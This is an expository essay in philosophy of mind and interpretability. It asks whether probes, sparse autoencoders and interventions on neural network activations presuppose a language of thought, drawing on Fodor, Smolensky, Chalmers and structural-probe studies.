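# Do interpretability probes presuppose a language of thought in neural networks?

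## What a language of thought is and what interpretability methods look for

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The language of thought hypothesis is the much older philosophical idea that thinking takes place in an inner code built like a language, with words that combine into sentences. Interpretability researchers often describe their findings in terms that fit this idea, writing that a network has a concept, represents a fact, or goes through the steps of a proof. It is less clear whether their methods require anything sentence-like inside the network, or whether only their descriptions of it are sentence-like.

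In a simple probing study, researchers give a language model true statements ("Paris is the capital of France") and false ones, and record the numbers the model computes partway through processing each statement. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to sort these numbers into "true" and "false". If the probe also sorts new statements well, the researchers conclude that the network represents that a statement is true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses early studies of this kind, one of which referred to extracting the model's beliefs.

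For that conclusion to be right, true and false statements must at least produce different activations in the network, and the difference must depend on whether the statements are true, not on an incidental feature of the dataset, such as the false statements being longer. Many people would also require the rest of the network to use this difference. The phrase "represents that Paris is the capital of France" can further suggest that the network contains an internal structure with separate parts for Paris, France and the relation between them, combined in the right order and marked as true. Such a structure would be a language of thought, but the probe could score equally well with or without it.

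### Sentences in the head

William of Ockham gave the idea of a language of thought its first systematic treatment around 1323, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in a 1975 book. The standard definition comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which contrasted a language of thought with the neural networks of the time. The definition has three parts, which can be illustrated with an example in propositional logic from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. In the example, A stands for "Gail is tall", B for "Alan is bald" and C for "Amanda is funny".

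The code has a combinatorial syntax. Some expressions are atoms, like A, and others are compounds, like "(A and B) or C", whose parts are atoms or smaller compounds.

It also has a compositional semantics, in which the meaning of a compound depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they are arranged. For example, when Gail is tall and Alan has a full head of hair, "if A then B" is false but "if B then A" is true. Both sentences have the same parts, so the difference comes from their arrangement.

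Finally, the syntax of expressions determines how they are processed. A machine that turns any expression of the form "P and Q" into P will turn "Gail is tall and Alan is bald" into "Gail is tall". It will do the same with a conjunction of two long disjunctions, because the rule depends only on the expression's form. Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that this form must play a causal role in the processing, so a system that contains structured expressions but runs without regard to their structure does not qualify.

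They illustrate the contrast with two imaginary machines. One has a tape, and whenever "A and B" appears on the tape, the machine writes "A". The other is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". Both machines get from the conjunction to its first half. But the longer expression on the tape contains the shorter one as a part, while the "A and B" node has no parts, only a label that does. Anyone could relabel the nodes without changing what the network does. Similarly, a researcher using a probe may choose a whole English sentence as a label, but we can't infer anything from that about the numbers it labels.

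Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from the content, which is what that state represents. Everyone can agree that the thought that Gail is tall and Alan is bald has a complex content. The language of thought hypothesis adds that the vehicle also has parts, and that these parts carry parts of the content.

Fodor had in mind a code that is distinct from English and every other spoken language, and that the thinker cannot observe by introspection. Sentences can exist in ink or in the positions of a row of switches, so the hypothesis does not claim that people talk silently to themselves. A person who reports thinking in pictures is therefore not a counterexample, and a chatbot that writes out its working in English does not by itself confirm the hypothesis.

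Some defenders accept only part of the hypothesis. The minimal version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires mental representations with a compositional semantics but leaves open how the mind processes them. Maps also have compositional structure, since the arrangement of their parts matters, but they seem to have no way of expressing "not" or "or". *The Best Game in Town*, a recent defence of the hypothesis by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, lists six properties of a language of thought, including discrete parts and logical operators, and treats them as somewhat independent scales on which a code can be more or less language-like.

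### What researchers measure

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The list at one layer for one piece of input is called an activation. In the language models behind today's chatbots, every word or word fragment has its own activation at every layer, and each layer adds its results to a running total that later layers take as input.

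A list of numbers is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and this gives sense to talk of directions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and an activation can lie further or less far along it. Researchers turned to directions partly because single entries proved hard to interpret: one entry often responds to several unrelated things. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode concepts as directions that add together. In symbols,

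$$h \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

where $h$ is the activation, each $\phi$ is the direction for one concept and each $\alpha$ measures how strongly that concept is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, separate a strong version, on which this holds for all concepts, from a weak one, on which it holds for some. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

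A probe is a small model that researchers train on a network's activations to predict a label they choose. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the network uses it.

Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions without using labels, and rebuild each activation from a handful of its entries. Training rewards them for rebuilding activations accurately and for using few entries. Researchers then name an entry based on the passages of text that activate it most strongly.

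To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers edit an activation and watch the output. They may remove the activation's component along a probe's direction, or replace it with the component from another input. If the output shifts as predicted, the component mattered. If the output doesn't change, the network may still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and their connections that researchers believe performs a particular computation. In a well-known example, two components work together to continue repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, they find the earlier B and predict that C comes next, whatever A, B and C are.

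### Five claims that come apart

Someone who says that a network represents a fact may be making any of five claims. These claims are easy to confuse, and a method can depend on one without depending on the others.

*Separability* is the claim that a simple function can read a given content from the activations. Content can be separable without being built from parts. A driver can tell from a traffic light's colour whether to go, but the red lamp has no part for the driver and no part for stopping. Similarly, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues observe that even a very simple network can have a single unstructured node for "John smokes". A probe on that node would be perfectly accurate. Nor does a language of thought strictly require separability. An encrypted letter on a disk still contains all its sentences, but no weighted sum of the bits would reveal its subject.

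*Reuse* is the claim that the same part occurs in the representations of different wholes, as "eggs" occurs on Monday's shopping list and again on Friday's. The linear representation hypothesis accounts for reuse, because the same direction can be part of any number of sums. But a sum doesn't record the order of its parts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) illustrates this with the sequence 2, 1, 7. Adding the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 gives the same total as adding those for 2, 7 and 1. Losing the order is harmless for a shopping list but can matter for a sentence.

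*Binding* is the claim that parts are tied to roles, so that "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get different encodings. One way to get binding is to have a separate atom for each combination of part and role, such as one for cats-as-chasers and an unrelated one for cats-as-chased, but then the two sentences no longer reuse the same atom for cats. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that, on such a scheme, the atom for John as the one who loves is no more related to the atom for John as the one who is loved than to an atom for having a handle. A natural language would also need an enormous number of such atoms.

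Zhang and McCoy favour a scheme that keeps both binding and reuse, the tensor product representation. It gives every filler (an item such as "cats") a vector $f$ and every role (a position such as subject) a vector $r$, multiplies each filler with its role, and adds the results:

$$f_{\text{cats}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}} + f_{\text{dogs}} \otimes r_{\text{object}}$$

The sign $\otimes$ means that every number in one vector multiplies every number in the other, which yields a grid. Suppose the subject role is (1, 0), the object role is (0, 1), "cats" is (3, 1) and "dogs" is (2, 5). Adding cats $\otimes$ subject to dogs $\otimes$ object gives a grid with 3, 1 as its first column and 2, 5 as its second. Swapping the animals swaps the columns. Multiplying the grid by the subject vector gives back (3, 1), so simple arithmetic can recover who is chasing. Role vectors don't have to be this simple,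 as long as none of them is a combination of the others. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues doubt that such a product counts as classical structure, because they think the original elements do not keep their identity inside it.

*Structure-sensitive processing* is the claim that later computation depends on how the parts of a representation are arranged. A payroll clerk works this way when he copies whatever is in the surname box onto an envelope, whether the name is Smith or Okafor. A network could bind parts together at one layer but ignore their arrangement at every later layer. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) discusses a stricter requirement from earlier work by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, on which a step between two thoughts is an inference only if a built-in rule covers it because of the structure of both thoughts, and nothing else causes the step. There is no such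 rule when "salt" merely calls up "pepper". The rule may still be invalid. For example, a machine could follow a formal rule to conclude "it rained" from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "the ground is wet", which is a fallacy. Mistakes in a model's reasoning are therefore poor evidence against structure-sensitive processing, and correct answers alone are poor evidence for it.

*Stable content* is the claim that a part means the same thing in every context where it occurs. Words don't always do this. "Kicked" and "bucket", for example, lose their usual meanings in the idiom "kicked the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn require only that a part make approximately the same contribution each time. One way to defend the claim is to say that context selects between meanings without changing them. Barez and colleagues define concepts this way. The sentence determines whether "bank" has to do with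 money or a river, but the concept of a financial institution, once identified, should stay much the same in every context. It is harder to defend the claim when context seems to alter the selected meaning itself. This may happen with "green" in "green apple" and "green pen", and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues note that having discrete parts does not rule out such changes in meaning.

The classical language of thought combines reuse, binding, structure-sensitive processing and approximately stable content. A successful linear probe most directly shows separability, which is far weaker than this combination.

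### Assuming, testing and leaving open

A method can assume, test, or leave open each of these claims. It assumes a claim if the claim is built into its procedure, so that the results take the form the claim describes whatever the network is like. It tests a claim if some possible result would count against it. It leaves a claim open if the results would look the same whether or not the claim is true.

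The same method often tests one claim while assuming another or leaving it open. A linear probe for truth tests separability, since the probe could fail, but leaves binding open. Zhang and McCoy show how to construct linear probes from a fitted tensor product representation, and these perform about as well as ordinary trained probes, so a linear probe's success is compatible with representations with or without roles. A sparse autoencoder assumes reuse, because it reconstructs every activation as a sum of entries from one shared dictionary. Poor reconstruction would cast doubt on that assumption, but good reconstruction does not prove that the network itself uses those entries as parts.

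An intervention can come closer to testing binding. Suppose researchers replace the subject component in the activation for "cats chase dogs" with the one for "foxes". If the model's output now identifies foxes as the chasers and still identifies dogs as the ones being chased, this supports the claim that the activation binds words to roles and that later processing preserves those bindings. If both answers change, or neither does, the result is evidence against that particular account of the roles.

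The word "presuppose" can also mean two different things. A claim may have to be true for a method to work, as mercury must expand with heat for a mercury thermometer to work. Or the claim may be part of how someone interprets the result, as when a parent sees 39 degrees and concludes that the child has flu. The thermometer still works if the child has some other illness. People who say that interpretability presupposes a language of thought could mean either. One way to find out which is to ask what would change if the claim were false. The truth probe would do no better than guessing without separability, but it could be just as accurate if the network had no inner sentences. In that case, the description "the network holds the sentence to be true" would be wrong.

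The two senses are closer together for sparse autoencoders. The method works only if activations are roughly a sum of a few reusable directions, because otherwise the reconstruction would be poor. A researcher who names an entry "the Golden Gate Bridge" and expects it to mean the bridge in every text is adding an interpretation. That interpretation assumes the entry has stable content, which the training never required. The added assumption is easy to miss because, as Williams and colleagues point out, researchers use "feature" both for a direction inside the model and for the property in the world that it supposedly represents.

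## Whether structured thought needs language-like parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn could not observe mental representations directly, so they argued for a language of thought from what minds can do. Each of their three main arguments starts from an ability that people seem to have and concludes that mental representations have parts, because parts would explain the ability better than any known alternative. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. Such an argument fails if people lack the ability or if something else explains it equally well, and critics have raised both objections.

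### What the three arguments would prove

People understand sentences they have never encountered, and there seems to be no longest sentence. The argument from productivity is that a finite brain cannot store a separate unstructured representation for each of an unlimited number of thoughts, so it must build most of them from parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a street light, which has only three states, with propositional logic, where A and B combine into "if A then B", which can itself be part of a longer formula. If the argument works, it establishes that thoughts are built from reusable parts and that whole thoughts can become parts of larger ones.

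The premise that people can think infinitely many thoughts is easy to doubt, because nobody has ever had infinitely many. The claim must be about what people could do with unlimited time and memory. The connectionists Rumelhart and McClelland, who modelled the mind with neural networks, rejected this idealisation and pointed to how badly people understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people do better with pencil and paper, which suggests that memory is the obstacle, and that everyone can follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. But they were willing to set the dispute aside, because they had another argument that doesn't assume an infinite capacity for thought.

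The argument from systematicity starts from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. By contrast, a tourist with a phrase book may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the difference by supposing that the two thoughts about John have the same parts in different arrangements. They expect animal thought to be systematic too, and bet that no animal can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but not the picture in which the triangle is larger. The argument supports reuse and binding, and also approximately stable content, since the two thoughts are about the same John and the same kind of loving.

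Systematic behaviour alone is weaker evidence of language-like parts than it looks. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on compositionality, describes a toy language that the philosopher Gareth Evans used to make this point. It has ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred simple sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised a hundred separate meanings. Both understand every sentence. Evans suggested telling them apart by teaching both a sentence with a new name in it. Only the first speaker will then understand the new name when it is combined with the other nine predicates.

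The third argument is from inferential coherence. People who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store." We don't meet anyone who can do this with two or four names but not with three. A single operation that detaches one item from any conjunction would explain why there are no such gaps. This argument bears more directly on structure-sensitive processing than the other two, because a mind could build all its thoughts from shared parts and still draw conclusions from them haphazardly.

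Fodor and Pylyshyn applied these arguments to neural networks by discussing small networks in which a single node stands for a whole proposition. They said that spreading each node over many units would make no relevant difference. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that their argument would also rule out a network built to simulate an ordinary computer, which everyone agrees could handle compositional meaning. He traced the mistake to the assumption that each concept has a fixed place in the network. In a computer's memory, the symbol for John can appear at different addresses in different formulas. A pattern spread over many units can also change with the position of the item it stands for, so that "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" are represented differently. If Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is instead read as covering only systems without classical parts,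 the simulated computer is exempt, but Chalmers thinks the argument then assumes what it was meant to prove.

### The coffee in the cup

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied that patterns over many units can have parts of a looser kind. For example, a network might represent a cup with coffee by a set of small features, some describing the cup and others, such as hot liquid and burnt odour, describing its contents. Removing the features that also belong to a cup without coffee leaves a part of the original pattern that can serve as a representation of coffee.

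Repeating the subtraction with a can, a tree or a man in place of the cup leaves a different remainder each time, because the coffee in a can is usually a dry powder and the coffee on a tree is a berry. Smolensky accepted this. He held that the remainders bear a family resemblance to one another, with no single feature that all of them must share, and that they overlap enough for later processing to treat them alike. So coffee can be separated from each pattern, but what is reused is only approximately the same across contexts. The example also leaves out binding, because a list of features doesn't record who did what to whom. The linear representation hypothesis requires the remainder to be roughly the same vector every time, and if coffee behaves as Smolensky described, a single direction for it will fit some contexts better than others.

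Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that family resemblance could not support reasoning. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid because "slower than" picks out the same relation each time. If it picked out merely similar relations, we would need to say what kind of similarity makes the inference valid. Both relations being transitive isn't enough. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about whether turtles are slower than Ferraris.

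This is a serious problem for words that inferences depend on, such as "slower" or "and". It seems less serious for coffee, because few inferences require the representation of coffee to be exactly the same for a cup and a can. Patterns can also differ without differing in meaning, just as two people can write "coffee" in different handwriting. But Smolensky's features have meanings of their own, such as "hot liquid", so when they vary, some of the content probably varies too.

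### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky's other proposal, the tensor product representation, deals with arrangement. For any number of fillers and roles, its formula is

$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

A trained network is unlikely to have role vectors as simple as (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the method doesn't need them to be that simple. Let "cats" be (3, 1) and "dogs" be (2, 5) again. We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. Simply adding the word vectors gives (5, 6) for both sentences.

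Now let the subject role be (2, 1) and the object role (3, 2). For "cats chase dogs", the sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 \\ 15 & 10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 7 \\ 17 & 11 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the first grid is cats ⊗ subject and the second is dogs ⊗ object. For "dogs chase cats", it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 10 & 5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 6 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 13 & 8 \\ 13 & 7 \end{pmatrix}$$

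The two sentences now have different encodings, although neither grid has a row or column that is recognisably "cats" or "dogs".

To recover the subject, we need a vector that gives 1 when multiplied with the subject role and 0 when multiplied with the object role, so that it keeps the subject's filler and removes the object's. The vector (2, −3) does this, because 2×2 − 3×1 = 1 and 2×3 − 3×2 = 0. Multiplying it with the rows of the first grid gives 12×2 − 7×3 = 3 and 17×2 − 11×3 = 1, which is (3, 1), or "cats". With the second grid it gives (2, 5), or "dogs". The vector (−1, 2) recovers the object in the same way, and this operation is called unbinding.

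The condition that no role vector is a combination of the others limits the number of roles. Vectors of two numbers allow only two roles. If we add a verb role of (5, 3), the sum of the other two, its dot product with (2, −3) is also 1, so retrieving the subject now returns "cats" plus "chase". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that unbinding can still be quite accurate in practice when the condition fails.

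The scheme could handle productivity by giving roles their own structure. In *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016), a letter's role in a string can be its place between two neighbouring letters, and that role is itself a product of vectors. The string's encoding is then a three-dimensional array. If every vector has ten numbers, this array has a thousand entries, compared with a hundred for a two-dimensional grid. Each further level of structure multiplies the size again, so a network of fixed size could represent only a limited number of levels unless it compressed the encoding.

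A real activation is a list, not a grid, so McCoy and colleagues use a more general formula, $W(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i) + b$. $W$ turns the grid into a list and may stretch or rotate it, and $b$ shifts it. The result can look like noise to a person, but later layers can easily undo the change. McCoy and colleagues note that the best-known rival schemes for storing symbols in vectors are special cases of this formula. If the formula fits a network well, we learn that the network combines fillers with roles, but not which of these schemes it uses.

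### Whether a part must be present to have effects

In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered that neither of Smolensky's proposals explains systematicity. They argued that only real constituents could explain it, and that a real constituent occurs whenever the whole occurs and is identical in every context. Writing "John loves the girl" requires writing "John", and the same word appears in "the girl loves John". The coffee example fails the second condition. The tensor product arguably meets it, since unbinding returns exactly (3, 1) for "cats" from either sentence, but it fails the first. The numbers 12, 7, 17 and 11 do not contain "cats" as a piece, and (3, 1) has to be computed from them.

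On one reading of this objection, something absent can't cause anything, so "cats" can't be why the network answers "cats". An experiment by Chalmers counts against this. He trained one network to compress each sentence into 13 numbers, using 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and the 125 matching passives. He then trained a second network on 75 of the pairs to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive, without extracting any of the words. When he gave it the other 50 active sentences, all 50 results decoded to the correct passive, and it did equally well in the opposite direction. A memorised table would have failed on the new sentences, so the second network must have been responding to structure in the codes.

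The experiment was small. It used five words for each slot, the second network had trained on 60 percent of the possible pairs, and the first had already seen all 250 sentences. Still, one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, and this looks like one. The result also qualifies a remark in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) that a system must unbind a tensor product before it can access the individual objects. That may be true when the system needs a particular object, but some operations can work on the whole code at once.

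If we add (foxes − cats) ⊗ subject to the first grid, we get exactly the grid for "foxes chase dogs", and a network that uses the grid should change its answer. So the filler affects the output even though it has no location of its own, and interventions on activations require only that it have this effect.

The other reading is closer to what Fodor and McLaughlin wrote. They objected that nothing about networks makes systematicity necessary, though they did not deny that someone could build a systematic network. An engineer can wire a network so that it represents "a loves b" only if it can also represent "b loves a", but could instead wire it so that the condition is being able to represent the last of the Mohicans.

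They are right that networks allow both, but so do brains. Chalmers observed that a human brain with slightly different wiring might not be systematic either. He argued that the relevant question is whether ordinary development reliably produces a systematic system, and he admitted that connectionists had no account of that at the time. Russin and colleagues report a further reply from Robert Hadley, who noted in 1997 that a programmer can also give a classical computer gaps. For example, a program could store well-formed sentences but be written not to process any in which a girl is the subject. So classical parts don't guarantee systematicity without suitable rules for using them.

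The rejoinder therefore leaves connectionists to explain why training so often produces systematic networks, if it does. It does not show that constituents in vectors have no causal role. The missing guarantee also hardly matters to a researcher studying an already trained network, because whether that network binds words to roles is a fact about its activations and weights, regardless of what other networks of the same design might have done.

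### Thinking in maps

Maps suggest another possible explanation of systematicity, one that does not involve networks. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue that maps are systematic, because the marks that show Boston north of New York can be rearranged to show New York north of Boston. Maps are also productive, because map-making conventions do not limit how many layouts a map can show.

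Maps don't have parts in the way that sentences do. You can cut a map into pieces in many ways, and no set of pieces is more basic than the others. A map also always expresses more than one proposition. If it places Boston north of New York, it also places New York south of Boston, and once someone adds Philadelphia, a reader can see its position relative to both cities without inferring it.

David Lewis argued that if thought is like a language, each belief is one sentence and we can count them. If it is like a map, any piece large enough to make something true according to the map contains smaller pieces that also do so. In that case, he wrote, "beliefs" is a bogus plural, and "You have beliefs the way you have the blues". A probe for "Boston is north of New York" might work perfectly on a map-like system, because the information is there, but it would not have found a separate item that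 is the belief.

But "not" and "or" are hard to express in a map, which limits what maps could explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that if Plácido Domingo doesn't sing, then either Gustavo Dudamel will conduct or the concert will be cancelled, and it is hard to see how to draw that belief. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp concludes that much human thought, but not all of it, could take place in maps, and that a simpler creature might think only in maps. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues add that the parts of a map are less independent than those of a sentence, since moving the symbol for a tree also changes its spatial relations to everything else on the map. Many cognitive scientists accept that thought uses several formats, and Fodor himself allowed for mental images alongside mental sentences.

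Systematicity is therefore good evidence for some kind of structure, but poor evidence that the structure is sentence-like. The argument from inferential coherence can better support the claim that it is sentence-like, at least for inferences that depend on "if", "or" and "not".

### Three positions on neural networks

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three views of how networks relate to symbols. Eliminativists hold that the success of neural networks lets us drop symbols from theories of thinking, except as rough summaries. Implementationalists hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one, roughly as transistors implement a computer program. Smolensky held an intermediate view, limitivism, on which networks approach symbol systems in some limit, but real networks only approximate them.

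Fodor and Pylyshyn were implementationalists. Russin and colleagues present their challenge as a dilemma: either networks fail to reproduce systematic thought, or they merely implement a classical system and we learn nothing new about thinking from them. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) disputes the second claim. Even if a network implements a symbol system, we can still ask what kind of compositionality it has, and whether it learned this from data or needed a designer to build it in. These questions are as much about thinking as about hardware. Chalmers objected instead that compositionality is only one aspect of the mind. By the same reasoning, a behaviourist could have told Fodor that any theory that accounts for conditioning merely implements behaviourism.

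It is also unclear when a network merely implements a classical architecture and when it is an alternative to one. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, described Smolensky's vectors as encoding classical trees and still rejected the proposal. But Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, asks whether models with a combinatorial syntax, and with processes sensitive to it, are non-classical at all. The answer depends on what counts as a language of thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fodor treated constituents as literal parts, so that an instance of the whole must include an instance of each. Smolensky's tensor products are not a language of thought if this is required, but some networks could have one if it is enough that the parts are recoverable and their arrangement governs the processing.

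McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, mainly because the tensor products they fitted to trained networks predicted the networks' behaviour well but imperfectly. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the fit could be imperfect even for a perfectly symbolic network if the researchers had chosen slightly wrong roles. McCoy and colleagues also leave open which limit is relevant. Their candidates include more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision and less noise. Until someone specifies the limit, it will be hard to say what would refute the view.

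The three positions do differ in how they interpret the part of an activation that a symbolic description leaves out. An implementationalist can treat it as noise. A limitivist will suspect that it contributes to the computation, perhaps by handling the statistical guesswork that natural language needs in addition to grammar. For an eliminativist, it may provide most of the explanation.

### Two recent versions of the hypothesis

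Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend the language of thought without relying on systematicity, partly because maps might explain it too. Instead, they look for six properties: discrete constituents, roles that are independent of their fillers, predicate-argument structure, logical operators, availability for automatic inference, and abstract content. If a language of thought is a real kind, these properties should tend to occur together, and finding two of them in a mental system should make the rest more likely. They support the hypothesis by pointing to such clusters in several separate fields of psychology.

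Their best-developed example is vision. When people follow several moving objects, the visual system keeps an "object file" on each, which picks out the object and stores some of its properties. People can forget an object's colour but remember its orientation, or the reverse. They can track an object while its colour and shape change. They also sometimes remember one object's colour as another's. These findings are hard to explain if the mind stores something like a picture, because the part of a picture that shows an object's colour also shows its shape. They make sense if the mind stores object, colour and shape as separate items that it can lose independently and recombine.

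Some researchers find support for language-like parts in how people learn new concepts. In one experiment, people learned invented words such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models with a full set of logical operators matched people's guesses better than models that relied on similarity to past examples, and adding operators like "all" and "some" improved the match further.

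The evidence about object files supports reuse and binding in human vision, but it doesn't obviously favour sentences over tensor products. A tensor product can also combine the same vector for red with different objects, and an error in the roles would produce a swap. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues doubt that tensor products meet Fodor and McLaughlin's first condition. They also suggest that the six properties cluster because each makes thought more expressive, which made it advantageous for them to evolve together. This leaves open whether training a network on text has the same effect. They do not claim that deep networks could never match the human data.

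In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini separates several hypotheses that share the name "language of thought". The weakest, the representational version, holds that some mental states represent things in a language-like way, with constituents that act as subjects and predicates and combine into simple and then complex sentences. The computational version adds that the mind processes these states by computation. Fodor's classical version adds that the states and the computations are digital, as in an ordinary computer, and the nonclassical version adds that they are not.

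Piccinini argues that facts about neurons can rule out theories of thought, whereas defenders of the classical version have often said that neuroscience bears only on how the brain implements thought. His reason is that representations are useless without an architecture that can process them, such as a processor and memory, and the architecture has to run on the available hardware. He argues that these facts rule out the classical version but not a nonclassical one, in which some neural states mirror part of the structure of natural language but encode it nondigitally, and processing depends on syntax together with many other features. He limits this to thinking closely tied to natural language and does not offer a detailed model.

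That version would fail the strict test, which allows only the form of two thoughts to cause the step between them. The evidence for it also comes from neurons, so applying it to artificial networks requires further argument. But Piccinini's way of reasoning does apply to them. The fact that a chatbot runs on digital chips does not show that it thinks in digital symbols, because the digits encode activations and weights, not words for cats and dogs. To find out whether it has a language of thought of either kind, researchers have to study how it computes with those activations.

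## Decoding studies: what a successful probe shows

A linear probe for grammar might give the activation for "dog" the label "noun" and the activation for "barks" the label "verb". To do this, it turns each activation $h$ into a probability for every label:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row of weights per label. Multiplying it with $h$ gives each label a score, $b$ shifts the scores, and softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$, but leaves the network alone, so as to minimise the loss

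$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i(y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ and $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability the probe gives to that label. If the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the example adds 0.11 to the sum. If it gives the right label only 0.1, the example adds 2.30.

The researcher chooses the labels, and they play no part in the network's training. A probe trained on "noun" and "verb" will put every word into one of these classes, even if the network groups words in a way that matches no standard grammatical category. The probe's answers are also discrete whether or not the network contains discrete parts, because the researcher fixed the list of possible answers.

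### Parse trees as distances

Labels can also describe relations between words. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the words "the store was out of food" stand next to each other, but it is the chef who has no food. A parse tree captures this by linking "was" directly to "chef", while "store" is four links away from "was". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for such trees in the activations of early language models. Their probe learns a matrix $B$ for which

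$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j$$

Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because these worked better in practice. Squared distances also suit trees, because two steps of length 1 at right angles give a squared distance of 2, so the steps can add up along a path. To recover a tree from the distances, they joined the words of each sentence using the shortest possible links, then compared the result with trees annotated by linguists.

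With BERT-large, the probe recovered 82.5 percent of the links. Linking every word to the next one recovers 48.9 percent, and the same probe recovered 59.8 percent from a network layer with random weights. BERT's training therefore contributed a good deal that the probe could not supply. The tree information also took up few dimensions, since the probe could recover it after projecting BERT's 1,024-dimensional activations down to 64 or 128 dimensions.

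A structural probe looks much closer to finding sentences in the network than a probe for nouns does, since a single matrix has to get the distances right for every pair of words in every sentence. But it could be perfect and still leave open whether the network encodes who is chasing whom in "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". In both trees, each animal is one link from "chase" and two links from the other animal. Hewitt and Manning's second probe, which predicts how deep each word is in the tree, doesn't settle this either, because both animals are one level below the verb.

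The probe also does not show that the network uses the tree. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt grants that probing is only a proxy, since it tests whether the model encodes something in a form that this probe can extract.

### Separating the network from the probe

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself. If the activations reveal which word is which, a flexible probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this kind of memorisation with a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appeared. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can do well only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy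 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. We learn little about ELMo from the second probe's slightly higher accuracy on real tags, because that probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units barely affected its accuracy on real tags but cut its accuracy on random ones to 80.6 percent.

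Control tasks can also change how researchers compare a network's layers. Probes predicted real tags slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that words are easier to identify from it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of control tasks. A control task gives a word like "love" the same tag every time, although in English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes it quite unlike the real task. This criticism seems right, and it means that high selectivity rules out memorised words as the explanation for a probe's success, but not every other shortcut.

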